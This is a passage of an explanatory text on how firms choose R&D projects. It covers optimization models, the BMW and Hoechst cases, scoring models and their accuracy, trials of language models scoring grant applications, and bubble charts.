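This newer evidence is weaker than the 1983 survey because it describes common practice without counting how many firms optimize. None of these surveys compares the results of firms that optimize with those of firms that don't. Too few firms used the models for such a comparison, so the surveys can't show whether the models work.

### Tests against managers' choices

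Researchers can test a model on past projects without waiting for firms to adopt it. In *Analytical Effectiveness of Mathematical Models for R&D Project Selection* (1973), Souder built four optimization models and gave them planning data from thirty real projects. Each model produced a list of projects to fund and an amount to spend on each. Souder compared these portfolios with three others: the one management had chosen, a pro rata split of the money, and the allocation that would have been best given which projects succeeded.

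The pro rata split shows what a firm could achieve without judging the projects, and the hindsight allocation shows the most it could have achieved. For example, suppose the pro rata split would have earned $10 million, management's choices $18 million, a model's choices $22 million and the hindsight allocation $30 million. Management would then have captured 40% of the possible improvement over the pro rata split, and the model 60%. If we compared the model with management alone, we would learn little about how much room for improvement remained.

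Souder concluded that the models "may be effective decision aids" if managers use them at the right point in a project's life, and that the best choice of model depends on what the managers want. The hindsight benchmark requires knowing how each project turned out, so this kind of test can cover only projects that went ahead. It can't show whether a model would have selected good proposals that managers had rejected.

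Souder's second study that year, *Utility and Perceived Acceptability of R&D Project Selection Models*, covered five organizations. Souder tested whether three kinds of model that maximized expected value could find better portfolios than the managers had chosen, judging by profit, return on investment, money spent on failures and money left unspent. Souder separately assessed whether the managers would be willing to adopt the models.

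One kind of model performed well in all five organizations, but managers found it acceptable in only two. A model's performance was generally not important to whether managers would adopt it. Souder concluded that, overall, the models were "largely irrelevant and managerially unacceptable" for the projects in the study. Still, the best model's results show that managers' refusal to use a model is not good evidence that it would have chosen badly.

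In *Methodology for increasing the adoption of R & D project selection models*, Souder, Maher and colleagues (1973) suggested that model builders had paid too little attention to R&D managers' attitudes. They proposed measuring those attitudes first and designing models around them.

### BMW's transmission projects

Loch and colleagues describe in detail what happened when a firm did try to adopt a model. They built it for a group at BMW that develops transmission technology until it is ready for use in a new car. In the 1990s the group had to prepare the "best powertrain 2000" and had collected 80 project ideas, of which ten were new technologies and the rest were improvements to existing parts.

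The group's engineers had previously chosen projects by experience, considering each one on its own. Fewer than half of the new technologies they developed ended up in cars. For example, a design might save fuel but be dropped after a test drive because the prototype was noisy and too expensive. A new manager came from outside the transmission unit, so he could not rely on the same experience. He decided that 20% of resources could go to projects driven by individual enthusiasm, but the other 80% needed an objective justification.

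The manager and his project leaders first made a table rating each project with pluses and minuses on a list of criteria. The table could show when one project was better than another on every criterion, but it could not help them choose between a project that saved fuel and one that improved acceleration. The manager discussed this with one of the researchers, whom he already knew, and they restated the problem as closing the gap between BMW's current transmissions and its targets.

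The group prepared the data in five steps:

1. It broke eight broad criteria, such as comfort and cost, into 41 that it could measure, such as acceleration from 0 to 100 km/h. This took the longest discussion, and the group then checked the list with marketing and senior managers.
2. It gave each broad criterion a weight and divided that weight equally among the specific criteria under it.
3. It scored current performance on a scale from 0, the level of BMW's weakest direct competitor, to 100, the target. The gap was the distance to 100.
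4. It estimated how many points each project would add or subtract on each criterion. The table had 3,280 cells, but a typical project affected only four or five criteria, so roughly 320 to 400 cells needed a number.
5. It estimated the person-years that each project would take, and noted which projects could not go into the same transmission.

For a single type of transmission, the model is:

minimize Σⱼ wⱼSⱼ, where Sⱼ = max(0, Gⱼ − Σᵢ bᵢⱼxᵢ), subject to Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ ≤ C

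Gⱼ is the gap on criterion j, wⱼ is the criterion's weight, and bᵢⱼ is the number of points project i contributes to it. Sⱼ is the gap that remains after the chosen projects. Project i needs cᵢ person-years, and C person-years are available over three years. Further rules exclude incompatible combinations, and the full version handles several types of transmission at once.

The model gives no credit for exceeding a target, so a project's value depends on which others the group funds. Suppose the gap in fuel economy is 40 points, and two projects would each add 30. The first one funded closes 30 points, and the second closes only the remaining 10. Scoring each project separately would credit the pair with 60 points, 20 too many. Loch and colleagues explained to the engineers that this was why no fixed ranking of the 80 projects could be right.

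The manager had ten employees work on the table part-time and meet weekly, and required everyone to present new ideas in the table's terms. The group first used it to decide between improving BMW's four-speed automatic transmission and developing a continuously variable one, which has no fixed gears. A chart showed senior managers which gaps the new transmission would close and where problems with noise, space and manufacturing cost would remain. They approved the group's proposal immediately, without considering staffing or conflicts with other projects, which seemed unimportant for a choice between two options.

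The group kept the table but never used the model to optimize. It looked for the projects that would reduce the weighted gaps most, which in effect made the table a scoring model. The manager estimated that he got about 80% of what he wanted. He showed the table to other departments, and the engine group started a pilot in March 1998. Outside his own group, he avoided the word "optimization".

Loch and colleagues offer two explanations for why the group stopped there. One is that flaws in the model made optimizing hardly worth the extra effort. The engineers estimated in round numbers, so many portfolios came out equal or nearly equal, and a small change to one estimate could produce a very different selection.

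The Clay Products figures show the same instability. Raising the budget from $1.7 million to $1.8 million changes the best set from five projects to three, replacing PE Filler-1, Cosmetic Grade and Adsorbant-100 with Drilling Fluid. The total value rises by only $0.05 million, so the firm would lose little by keeping the original five, and the engineers on PE Filler-1 would reasonably object to losing their project for so small a gain.

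The BMW model also gave a single answer and did not account for uncertainty. Loch and colleagues built a simulation to deal with this, but the group had no time to learn it. The engineers could not follow the calculation even in an example with three projects and three criteria. The software stopped at different solutions with the same score depending on where it started, and some of these made less sense to the engineers than others. The software was a new version and at first had a bug.

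Their other explanation is that people learn a method like this through practice and repeated help, not from written instructions alone. The engineers were learning mathematical programming and new software at the same time, and they needed the researchers' help whenever the structure of the model changed. Both groups had set aside limited time, and progress stopped when it ran out. If this explanation is right, a more sophisticated model could have made matters worse, because it would have taken longer to learn.

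The case doesn't show which explanation matters more. Nobody measured how much better an optimized portfolio would have been, so the judgment that the gain would be marginal is untested. The manager thought the group's method was too simple, and the group became interested in optimization again when staff became scarce, which makes sense because optimization matters most when projects compete for the same people. But Loch and colleagues expected the group to settle for the benefits it already had.

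### General Motors and a possible success

Part of BMW's difficulty came from treating every project as all or nothing. Beaujon, Marin and McDonald (2001), in *Balancing and optimizing a portfolio of R&D projects*, examined the effect of letting a firm fund projects in part. Their model included limits on capital, staff and strategic priorities, and they tested it on a problem based on project selection at General Motors. Allowing partial funding made the problem easy enough to solve in a spreadsheet, even with many projects.

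If Clay Products could fund part of a project, it would spend $2.0 million by following its ranking by NPV per dollar. It would fund the top three projects and 70% of Drilling Fluid, for a total NPV of about $17.4 million. This assumes that 70% of the money buys 70% of the value. An understaffed project might finish late and keep most of its value, or it might never work and be worth nothing.

Beaujon and colleagues tried several plausible assumptions about how a project's value depends on its funding. Their examples suggested that value would often not be proportional to funding, but they found no agreed formula to use instead, so they kept the assumption of proportionality for practical reasons. In the test problem, the spreadsheet version gave reasonable results, and the selection was fairly robust to large changes in the projects' values. They warn that this might not be true of other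 portfolios. The test suggests that an optimization model need not be as unstable as BMW's, but it isn't evidence that General Motors used the model to make decisions.

Clarke describes an apparently successful introduction in Britain, where Bell and Read reported introducing a linear programming model, which also allows partial funding, at the Gas Council and at a regional branch of the electricity authority. A research director had some involvement with the model, but Clarke could not tell who used it or whether it became routine. At Monsanto, Souder introduced a model for selecting, budgeting and scheduling projects, but a year later the company had stopped using the selection part. American Cyanamid, another chemical company, also introduced an optimization model, but there is no clear record that it was used regularly.

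Organizations have since applied related methods to other kinds of decisions. In *Portfolio decision analysis*, Liesiö, Salo and colleagues (2021) reviewed 148 articles from 2006 to 2019 on mathematical models for choosing among many options. A substantial share described real applications or used examples drawn from them. The applications include infrastructure maintenance, military equipment and health services as well as R&D.

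This shows the models are useful to some organizations, but it's limited evidence about R&D. An agency that repairs similar structures every year can learn from past costs and results more easily than a firm developing a new technology. The review also includes some weighted scoring methods alongside optimization, and a published application may describe only one decision.

At least one firm's use of formal valuation, which estimates what each project is worth without choosing a portfolio, is more clearly documented. *Valuation of R and D Projects Using Options Pricing and Decision Analysis Models* describes a pilot on 13 early-stage projects at the research center of Westinghouse, an American industrial company. The center then applied the method more widely.

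### Why managers don't optimize

**Poor inputs.** Baker and Pound blamed a shortage of historical data, among other things. Clarke also cites Hurter and Rubenstein, who reported that the most common objection to the models was that they needed data firms did not have. Hurter and Rubenstein replied that the objection holds only if the data would cost more to collect than better decisions would be worth.

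The Industrial Research Institute had a similar experience in the 1990s. According to *R&D Portfolio Evaluation*, by Davis, Tritle and colleagues, one of the institute's subcommittees set out to develop techniques for choosing the best possible portfolio. The two articles it produced covered estimating a project's probability of success and resolving uncertainty, which suggests that its members found the estimates harder to produce than the algorithms.

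Poor data can't fully explain why firms rarely use optimization models, because financial ranking uses the same forecasts. The managers Liberatore and Titus interviewed relied heavily on financial methods but did not optimize, even though the basic optimization problem needs only values, costs and a budget. Poor data are a much better explanation for why firms would avoid mean-variance optimization, which needs thousands of correlations that nobody has measured.

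Some managers' estimates may also be better than critics assume. Clarke reports that Souder found a close match at Monsanto between managers' estimated probabilities of success and what later happened. But as Clarke points out, people may work harder on projects they expect to succeed.

**Missing considerations.** The critics whom Clarke cites complained that models ignored multiple goals, treated risk badly and assumed a firm chooses its projects all at once. Rubenstein argued that managers make these decisions day by day, as markets change and experiments fail. Schmidt and Freeland (1992), in *Recent progress in modeling R&D project-selection processes*, add that optimization models ignore the organization in which people make the decision. They describe a newer approach, dating from the 1970s, that uses models to help managers understand a decision instead of giving them an answer.

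An optimization model also takes the list of candidates as given. If every candidate is a small product upgrade, the model can only select small product upgrades. In *Managing innovation portfolios* (2022), Si, Kavadias and Loch argue that firms put too much effort into selecting from a list of candidates and too little into creating projects that would serve their strategy. Their later article, *Innovation Portfolio Management*, draws on feedback from seventy chief executives and technology chiefs to make a similar complaint about the standard methods that firms already use, so the problem is not specific to optimization.

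Adding the considerations a model leaves out doesn't guarantee that managers will use it. BMW's model had 41 criteria and accounted for conflicts between projects, yet the group still didn't use it to optimize its portfolio. Financial ranking leaves out far more but remains popular, perhaps because managers can easily see what it omits and discuss it separately.

**Small gains over simple rules.** Once Clay Products had ranked its projects by NPV per dollar, optimizing would have gained it nothing at its actual budget. Clarke also cites Moore and Baker, who found that well-designed scoring models ranked projects in much the same order as optimization models. A strong correlation between rankings can still hide some costly differences, though.

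In all five organizations in Souder's second study, one of the models found a better portfolio than managers had chosen. But Souder compared the models with the managers' actual choices, not with a simple ranking by value per dollar, which might have achieved most of the same improvement. To find out, a researcher would have to run both methods on the same past projects.

Clarke reports that another of Souder's reviews rated optimization models as more realistic and flexible, but scoring and financial models as easier and cheaper to use. Software has since become much cheaper and faster, and a spreadsheet can now solve problems that once needed a specialist. But firms still have to agree on the estimates and explain why one project was chosen over another.

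*Factors Affecting Adoption of a Quantitative Method for R&D Project Selection* reports a test of a model that estimated the risks of projects in a working R&D organization. People were more willing to adopt the model if they valued the information it produced. Clarke describes what appears to be the same trial, at a manufacturer of capital goods. Some participants said they might not use such a model routinely because it was too complex or the extra data were not worth collecting. BMW's engineers made a similar choice when they kept only the table, which gave them useful information.

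**Loss of discretion.** BMW's engineers worried that someone would fund a project they disliked because it had the highest number. The manager reassured them that the numbers mattered less than the discussion. Clarke notes that researchers may also see formal selection methods as a threat to their freedom to choose interesting problems.

A ranked list poses a similar threat, but managers can override it more easily. They can move one project up and drop another from the bottom. In an optimized portfolio, one change can affect several other projects. Suppose Clay Products has $2.0 million and a senior manager insists on funding Mineral Replacement, which is not in the best set. The best choice is then to drop PE Filler-1 and also add Cosmetic Grade, which lowers the total from $16.3 million to $15.1 million. It is useful to know that the manager's preference costs $1.2 million, but the manager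 may not want that figure recorded.

The evidence on whether this puts managers off is mixed. Souder found that better performance did little to persuade managers to adopt a model, which suggests they had other concerns. In the field trial, however, people's views about how the model would change their organization's procedures mattered less than management theorists had expected, and its usefulness to them mattered more.

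## Scoring models

The table that BMW's engineers kept was in effect a scoring model, which gives each project a weighted total of its ratings. The ratings can cover considerations that are hard to price, such as strategic fit. Many of the firms that Cooper and colleagues interviewed said they used scoring models, but managers often dropped them because some had unsuitable criteria and others were awkward to use in meetings.

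### How managers build and use a scorecard

Cooper and colleagues thought the American arm of Hoechst, a chemical company, had one of the best scoring models they had seen. The company had refined it over several years. The model has 19 questions in five groups, called factors.

| Factor | Number of questions | Examples of what managers rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 3 | Cash flow over five years; time until sales begin |
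| Fit with business strategy | 2 | Impact on the business, from minimal to critical |
| Strategic leverage | 4 | Patents and other protection; how long the product will last in the market |
| Probability of commercial success | 6 | Need for the product; strength of the competition |
| Probability of technical success | 4 | Size of the technical gap; availability of people and facilities |

Managers answer each question on a scale from 1 to 10, and Hoechst wrote descriptions of what 1, 4, 7 and 10 mean. For people and facilities, 1 means the company would have to hire or build them, and 10 means they are immediately available. These descriptions, called anchors, make it more likely that two managers who both give a 7 mean the same thing.

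The company adds up the ratings within each factor, then adds the five factor totals after weighting them. A factor's influence on the score therefore depends on its number of questions as well as its weight. Six questions about commercial success can contribute up to 60 points before weighting, while two about strategy can contribute only 20. A firm that wants both factors to count equally has to give strategy three times the weight.

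Hoechst uses the final score twice. At a gate, a project should reach at least 50% of the maximum, although managers also consider other things. This is a fairly low bar, since a project rated 5 on every question would pass. Managers then rank newly approved projects by score alongside those already under way, and use the ranking to decide which get resources first.

The Value Based Scorecard that Cooper and Sommer proposed in 2023 is shorter, with five criteria for major projects. For small projects, they suggest a simpler scorecard or just the payback period. The table below rates two invented projects, a faster pump and a self-cleaning filter, from 0 to 10 on each of the five criteria.

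| | Pump | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Importance to the firm's mission and strategy | 6 | 9 |
| Appeal to customers | 5 | 9 |
| Use of the firm's existing strengths | 9 | 5 |
| Technical feasibility | 9 | 4 |
| Financial reward compared with risk | 6 | 7 |
| **Score out of 100 with equal weights** | 70 | 68 |
| **Score out of 100 with weights of 30%, 30%, 10%, 10% and 20%** | 63 | 77 |
| Remaining cost ($ million) | 2.5 | 4.0 |
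| **Second score per $ million** | 25 | 19 |

With equal weights, the pump scores slightly higher than the filter. If managers give more weight to strategy and customers, the filter scores much higher. Dividing these reweighted scores by each project's remaining cost puts the pump ahead again.

Cooper and Sommer normally give all five criteria about the same weight, because managers struggle to agree on weights unless someone has studied how past projects turned out. A manager who has seen the ratings could choose weights that favor a particular project, so it makes sense to settle the weights before rating the projects.

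The scales also have to match, so that a 5 for customer appeal is worth as much as a 5 for financial reward. One method Cooper and Sommer describe is to write a midpoint statement for each scale and check that managers consider all the midpoints equally good.

### Common faults and their remedies

A score looks more precise than the judgments behind it. With equal weights, one more point on any of the filter's ratings would erase the pump's lead. A Hoechst executive compared scoring projects to measuring a soft banana with a micrometer. Anchors help a little, and managers can treat projects within a few points of each other as tied.

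A good first impression of a project can also raise its rating on every criterion, which psychologists call a halo effect. Managers at the Royal Bank of Canada noticed that projects with a high rating on one criterion tended to get high ratings on many others, and over the years they cut their list to five criteria. A shorter list counts the same impression fewer times, though it doesn't remove the halo effect. The similar ratings may also partly reflect real links between the criteria, since a product that customers love is likely to earn more.

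Scores often bunch together. The six projects at Clay Products, the company in Cooper and Sommer's example, scored between 65.1 and 82.5 out of 100, although the largest NPV was 39 times the smallest. One remedy is forced ranking, in which managers must put the projects in order. A telecommunications supplier in the study by Cooper and colleagues ranked its projects separately by rate of return, NPV and strategic importance, then averaged the three ranks. In their illustration, Project Alpha came second, second and first, for an average of 1.67. Project Epsilon came fourth, first and second, for an average of 2.33. Epsilon's NPV, adjusted for technical risk, was more than twice Alpha's, but it ranked only one place higher on NPV. Ranking separates projects with similar scores, but it discards the size of the differences between them.

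Another problem is that large projects tend to score well if the criteria leave out cost. Cooper and colleagues saw this at one firm and suggested ranking projects by score per dollar of R&D spending. The Clay Products figures show that this can select a worse set of projects. With the actual budget of $1.5 million a quarter, ranking by score alone selects the best set, worth $14.1 million. Ranking by score per dollar puts Adsorbant-100 first because it costs only $0.1 million a quarter, even though its NPV is the lowest of the six. The firm would then choose projects worth $9.45 million and leave $0.4 million unspent.

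Dividing a project's score by its cost makes sense only if a project with twice the score is worth about twice as much. Adsorbant-100 scored 65.1 with an NPV of $0.15 million, and Drilling Fluid scored 69.1 with an NPV of $5.8 million. Scores include more than NPV, but these two projects are unlikely to have been almost equally valuable. It is safer to divide the financial value by cost and use the result as one of the scoring criteria. The Value Based Scorecard allows this by including the productivity index under financial reward.

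Adding up ratings can also hide a fatal weakness, because strong ratings elsewhere make up for it. Cooper and Sommer therefore set a minimum on some criteria. If the minimum for technical feasibility were 5, managers would stop the filter however much customers wanted it. Minimums work well for problems that would definitely stop a project, such as a certain ban by regulators, but less well for projects that are merely unlikely to succeed. The new technology in the earlier ECV example had only a 20% chance of technical success and would probably fall below a feasibility minimum, yet it had the highest expected value of the three projects.

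Scorecards can mislead because they add reward and the chance of success, whereas expected value multiplies them. A project rated 9 for reward and 1 for chance of success gets the same total as one rated 5 for both. Some evaluators avoid this by scoring opportunity and feasibility separately and plotting one against the other.

Finally, a scoring model misses overlap between projects, as in BMW's fuel economy example. Managers can reduce the problem by choosing one project, rescoring the others on the assumption that it will succeed, and choosing the next. This takes more time and still doesn't show whether the whole portfolio has a sensible mix. Cooper and Edgett acknowledge that scoring models can be poor at achieving or showing balance.

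### Do scores predict success?

Cooper and Sommer write that scoring models have predicted the outcomes of new products before development with up to 83% accuracy. The study they cite is weaker than this suggests. *A Dutch test with the NewProd-Model* (Bronnenberg and van Engelen, 1988) evaluated a scoring model that Cooper had built from *Project NewProd*, a Canadian study that compared winners and losers among almost 200 new products. The model correctly classified 84% of the 19 products in the Dutch test.

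All 19 products were already on the market, so the study did not test predictions made before development. People who score a product after its launch may know how well it sold, which could influence their ratings. The sample contained nine clear successes and ten clear failures, and leaving out middling products makes classification easier. Predicting failure for every product would have been right 53% of the time. With only 19 products, the model's true accuracy could plausibly be between about 60% and 97%.

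Bronnenberg and van Engelen thought the results varied too much for managers to rely on the model unless a prediction was clear-cut. They then added a minimum for each factor, which raised the number of correct classifications to 18 of 19. But they tested the minimums on the same products, so the improvement may not carry over to new ones. They planned to test the revised model on nine products that had not yet reached the market.

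A Canadian program for inventors offers better evidence. *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success* (Åstebro and Koehler, 2007) describes how the program's analysts rated each idea on 37 criteria as very good, moderate or critically flawed. An analyst then gave the idea an overall grade from A to E, using judgment rather than a formula, and a group of analysts agreed on the final grade. They did this before anyone knew the outcome. Researchers later telephoned the inventors to ask whether they had ever sold the product.

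| | Ideas from 1989–1993 | Ideas from 1994–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas in the sample | 559 | 465 |
| Ideas that reached sale | 60 (11%) | 40 (9%) |
| Accuracy of the analysts | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| Accuracy of always predicting failure | 89.3% | 91.4% |
| Sales among ideas graded A, B or C | 45 of 148 (30%) | 14 of 76 (18%) |
| Sales among ideas graded D or E | 15 of 411 (4%) | 26 of 389 (7%) |

Always predicting failure would have been more accurate than the analysts in both periods, but would not have helped anyone find a good idea. The last two rows are more informative. In the first period, ideas with one of the top three grades were about eight times as likely to reach the market as the rest. In the second, that ratio fell to less than three, and the analysts gave low grades to 26 of the 40 ideas that reached the market. The analysts' accuracy still rose, because they recommended fewer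 ideas and most ideas fail.

Reaching sale is a low standard, since any revenue counted, but the grades also tracked profit. Among ideas that sold, the median return was 26% for those graded A or B, −13% for C and −29% for D. A bad grade might have caused some failures by discouraging inventors, but Åstebro and Koehler cite an analysis that found this effect was small.

Åstebro and Elhedhli (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Simple Decision Heuristics*, tested a simple rule that counts an idea's good and bad ratings separately, using ideas rated on the same number of criteria. In a proper out-of-sample test, on later ideas they had not used to build the rule, it correctly predicted 86.0% of outcomes. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of those later ideas sold. If the share was similar to that in the table, always predicting failure would have been slightly more accurate.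 The rule could still be useful if the ideas it favored sold much more often than the others.

Managers also can't tell from a good score how likely a project is to succeed. Åstebro and Koehler found that the Canadian analysts ranked ideas well, but that their judgments implied far too high a chance of success. The researchers propose linking each grade to the success rate of past ideas with that grade. A firm would have to keep this record up to date. In the first period, 71% of the ideas graded A sold, but in the second the analysts gave only two ideas an A, and neither sold.

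### Why equal weights often work

A firm with good records could calculate which weights would have best predicted its past results. Åstebro and Koehler tried this on the Canadian ideas. Their formula classified 80.5% of the first sample correctly but only 66.2% of the second. The accuracy of a formula that imitated the analysts' decisions fell from 78.2% to 72.0%. Part of the drop may come from the formulas recommending too many ideas rather than the wrong ones, which a single accuracy figure can't show.

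*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) explains why equal weights often do about as well as fitted ones. One reason is that moderate changes in the weights usually have little effect on the ranking. Suppose two criteria are uncorrelated and equally spread out. One manager gives the first criterion twice the weight of the second, and another does the opposite. Their scores will still have a correlation of 0.8.

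The other reason is that fitted weights reflect chance patterns in the data. Dawes estimates that a firm may need 15 to 20 past cases for each criterion before fitted weights predict new cases better than equal ones. For Hoechst's 19 questions, that would mean 285 to 380 finished projects with known results. Using fewer criteria helps. Åstebro and Koehler fitted weights to the Canadian ideas from 1989 to 1992 and used them to predict outcomes for 1993. A formula with four criteria was right 82.6% of the time, compared with 71.9% for one with all 34 usable criteria.

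Dawes compares the methods on several sets of data. The last three columns below show the correlation between predictions and outcomes.

| Outcome | Cases | Criteria | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' first-year grades | 90 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
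| Professors' ratings of graduate students | 111 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Fitted weights did best only for the psychiatric diagnoses, where there were 78 patients for each criterion. Equal weights beat the human judges every time, though the judges' result for professors' ratings comes from only 23 students. Dawes concludes that experts are good at choosing criteria and rating cases on them, but bad at combining the ratings in their heads. In one study, doctors rated features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. A formula using those ratings predicted how long the patients would survive, but the doctors' overall judgments of severity did not.

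There is also some evidence from business. Åstebro and Koehler cite a study in which 51 venture capitalists judged young companies with an average accuracy of 17% to 40%, depending on the conditions, while a model with equal weights reached 60%. Jetter and Albar (2013), in *Fast and Frugal Heuristics for New Product Screening*, found that simply counting a project's good points worked about as well as the best fitted formula. But they invented the 52 projects in their test, so the test can't show how well either method predicts real results. The Canadian analysts are a partial exception to Dawes's rule, since they combined the ratings by judgment and did about as well as the formulas in the first period, perhaps because their procedure was highly structured.

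Equal weights work as intended only if the ratings are similarly spread out on each criterion. If every project gets a 6 or 7 for strategy but anything from 2 to 9 for reward, reward will largely decide the ranking. Dawes therefore rescales the ratings so that each criterion has the same spread before adding them.

Second, the criteria should not have a strong negative correlation. Projects with large rewards often have a low chance of success. If the two criteria in the earlier example had a correlation of −0.5 instead of zero, the correlation between the two managers' scores would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. The choice of weights then matters much more, and a firm choosing between safe and bold projects can't assume that equal weights are good enough.

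### Language models as scorers

Scoring takes a lot of experts' time, so researchers have tested whether language models could do some of it. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had six models score 2,267 grant applications from 2023. The applications came from two British research councils, one for social science and one for engineering and physical sciences. The models received the councils' assessment criteria but only the vision and approach sections of each application. The main model scored each application ten times, with slightly different instructions, and the researchers averaged the scores.

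They measured agreement with rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores put the applications in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The table shows averages for the best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B.

| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Model and average reviewer score | 0.26 |
| Model and one reviewer | 0.19 |
| Two reviewers | 0.24 |
| Model and average panel score | 0.17 |
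| Model and one panel member | 0.14 |
| Two panel members | 0.38 |

The model agreed with a reviewer slightly less than two reviewers agreed with each other. It did much worse compared with panel members, who scored only shortlisted applications and had already seen the reviewers' scores and comments. Given two applications, the model would pick the reviewers' preferred one 57% to 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

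The model's scores were also higher than the reviewers' and varied only about a third as much. A funder could not apply the same cut-off to both sets of scores, but could still use the model's ranking.

An earlier trial had similar results. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), by Sandström and Thelwall, used 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. The highest correlation between model and expert scores was 0.33, about 56% of the correlation between reviewers. The best model had a correlation of 0.24 with full texts and did better with only titles and summaries. Thelwall and colleagues also cite a trial at a single physics facility, where correlations ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 depending on the year and the tool.

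These trials compare models with experts, who often disagree, rather than with the results of the research, so they can't show whether a model chooses better projects than a panel does. The British council also required the researchers to work offline in a secure system, which limited them to fairly small models, so their results are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

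The Spanish foundation la Caixa already uses language models to identify weak applications, and people check the proposed rejections. The check is important because, with a correlation of 0.26, rejecting the model's bottom fifth would discard roughly one in ten of the applications that reviewers put in their top fifth. Random rejection would discard one in five. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that a model could also replace one of several reviewers, but warn that applicants may start writing for the model instead of for experts.

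### Is the discussion worth more than the score?

Users of the Value Based Scorecard told Cooper and Sommer that its main benefit was the discussion. Evaluators score the project independently, then see everyone's scores on a screen. A facilitator points out the largest disagreements and asks the highest and lowest scorers to defend their scores. The group then decides, usually within an hour for a major project.

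In Cooper and Sommer's example, only the R&D director scored the project poorly, with low ratings for technical feasibility and customer appeal. The director may know about a technical problem that the others have missed, and averaging the scores would hide it. Scoring independently also means that junior managers commit to a view before they hear what their bosses think. A marketing director at St-Hubert, a Canadian food company, said that scorecards had led to better decisions and helped departments understand why the firm did or didn't invest in a project.

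But this evidence comes from satisfied users and the scorecard's designers. Firms that rely on scoring models rate their portfolios fairly well in surveys, though those ratings don't separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of the score.

The Canadian analysts discussed every idea before they agreed on a grade. In 56 cases, they decided differently from a simple formula applied to their own ratings. About one in ten of those ideas reached sale, whether the analysts' decision was more or less favorable than the formula's. Departing from the formula apparently did not make their decisions more accurate, although 56 cases are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Thelwall and colleagues also cite a 2012 study by Fogelholm and others, which found that panel discussion did not make reviews of medical grant proposals more reliable. Discussion can also reinforce a shared prejudice,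 such as a dislike of unfamiliar ideas.

A firm that uses the scorecard could test the claim with little extra work, because it already collects scores before the discussion. It would need to ask evaluators to score each project again afterward, then compare both sets of scores with the projects' results a few years later. It would also need to follow up some rejected projects, perhaps by checking whether a competitor launched something similar. If the first scores predict success as well as the second, the discussion may still help managers accept a decision, but it isn't helping them choose better projects.

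## Bubble charts

Many firms also use bubble charts, because scoring models are poor at showing balance. The charts are adapted from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) growth-share matrix, which companies have used since the 1970s to sort their existing businesses. Bubble charts instead show projects, many of which have no sales yet.

### How to draw and read one

Cooper and colleagues reproduce a chart from a division of a large chemical company, which they call Company T. One axis shows each project's reward, measured by an NPV that allows for the chance of commercial failure. The other shows the probability of technical success. Circle size shows a project's spending for the year, shading shows its product line, and color shows how close it is to launch. The chart has four quadrants.

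| Quadrant | Reward | Chance of technical success | What Company T had there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearls | High | High | Two projects, one of them well funded |
| Oysters | High | Low | Three projects, none with much money |
| Bread and Butter | Low | High | More than 50% of spending, including a large cluster of product renewals |
| White Elephants | Low | Low | A third of the projects and about 25% of spending |

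So Pearls and Oysters together received less than about a quarter of the money. Cooper and Edgett think this was a poor portfolio because the division wanted to grow rapidly. They would cut many of the White Elephants, and they think the Oysters were badly underfunded. The same spending on Bread and Butter might be sensible in a mature business that mainly has to produce steady cash.

If a circle's area represents spending, a $4 million project's circle is twice as wide as a $1 million project's. With a fixed budget, the total area of the circles can't change. A manager who wants to add a $2 million project has to remove or shrink other circles by the same amount, so everyone can see which projects would lose funding.

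This works only if the circles show resources the firm actually has. At Acme, the short-staffed company mentioned earlier, circles based on project leaders' requests would have covered more than twice the correct area.

A risk-reward chart shows little about timing, so Company T also drew a bar chart of spending by launch date. It showed 35% of the money going to projects due to launch within a year and 30% to projects due the year after. Nearly every firm that Cooper and colleagues studied also used pie charts to show how it divided spending among project types.

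### Variants

A circle's position suggests that managers know a project's reward and chance of success exactly. Some businesses at 3M, a manufacturer of industrial and consumer goods, draw ellipses instead. They make high and low estimates of both quantities, and a larger ellipse means more uncertainty. Suppose the lines between the quadrants are at $5 million and 50%. A project with an NPV between $2 million and $9 million and a 30% to 60% chance of success would spread across all four quadrants, so it would be too early to call it a Pearl or an Oyster. But size no longer represents spending, so managers can't see what they would have to give up to add a project.

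Procter & Gamble experimented with a three-dimensional chart of NPV, time to launch and probability of commercial success. The company estimated NPV by Monte Carlo simulation. Managers gave a low, a likely and a high figure for each input, such as revenue, cost and launch date. A computer used these to generate thousands of random scenarios and calculated the NPV in each. The chart showed each project as a sphere, with a bar through it for the range of NPVs.

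The simulation can't correct for ranges that managers make too narrow. Given the company's past forecast errors, a bar that covered much less than a factor of two would probably be too narrow.

Other firms build the axes from scores. Reckitt & Colman, a British maker of household products, plotted how attractive a product concept was against how easy it would be to implement. The attractiveness score combined six ratings, including customers' intention to buy and the product's advantage over competitors. Specialty Minerals, spun off from the drug maker Pfizer, rated projects on seven factors for its gate decisions and reused five of them for its chart. It combined financial attractiveness and competitive advantage into "value", and the other three factors (customer interest, technical feasibility and fit with its capabilities) into "probability of success".

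These charts rely less on NPV, which nobody can estimate well early in a project. But they have the same faults as scoring models. A halo effect, for example, would make projects line up between the chart's worst and best corners, and managers might not notice that a valuable project is also very risky.

### What firms complained about

Charts with NPV on one axis depend on the same doubtful forecasts as financial ranking. Firms could also draw too many bubble charts. Cooper and colleagues list nine quantities that a firm might plot, enough for 36 charts. One executive complained of "Maps, endless maps!" while leafing through more than a dozen.

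Managers also found it hard to turn the charts into decisions. Unlike a ranked list, a chart only gives them something to discuss. Reckitt & Colman and the Royal Bank of Canada both tried using charts at gate meetings and soon stopped. At Reckitt & Colman, the charts had added to the confusion. A telecommunications supplier used them afterward to check the balance of its portfolio, but it wasn't clear whether the company would cancel projects if the balance was wrong.

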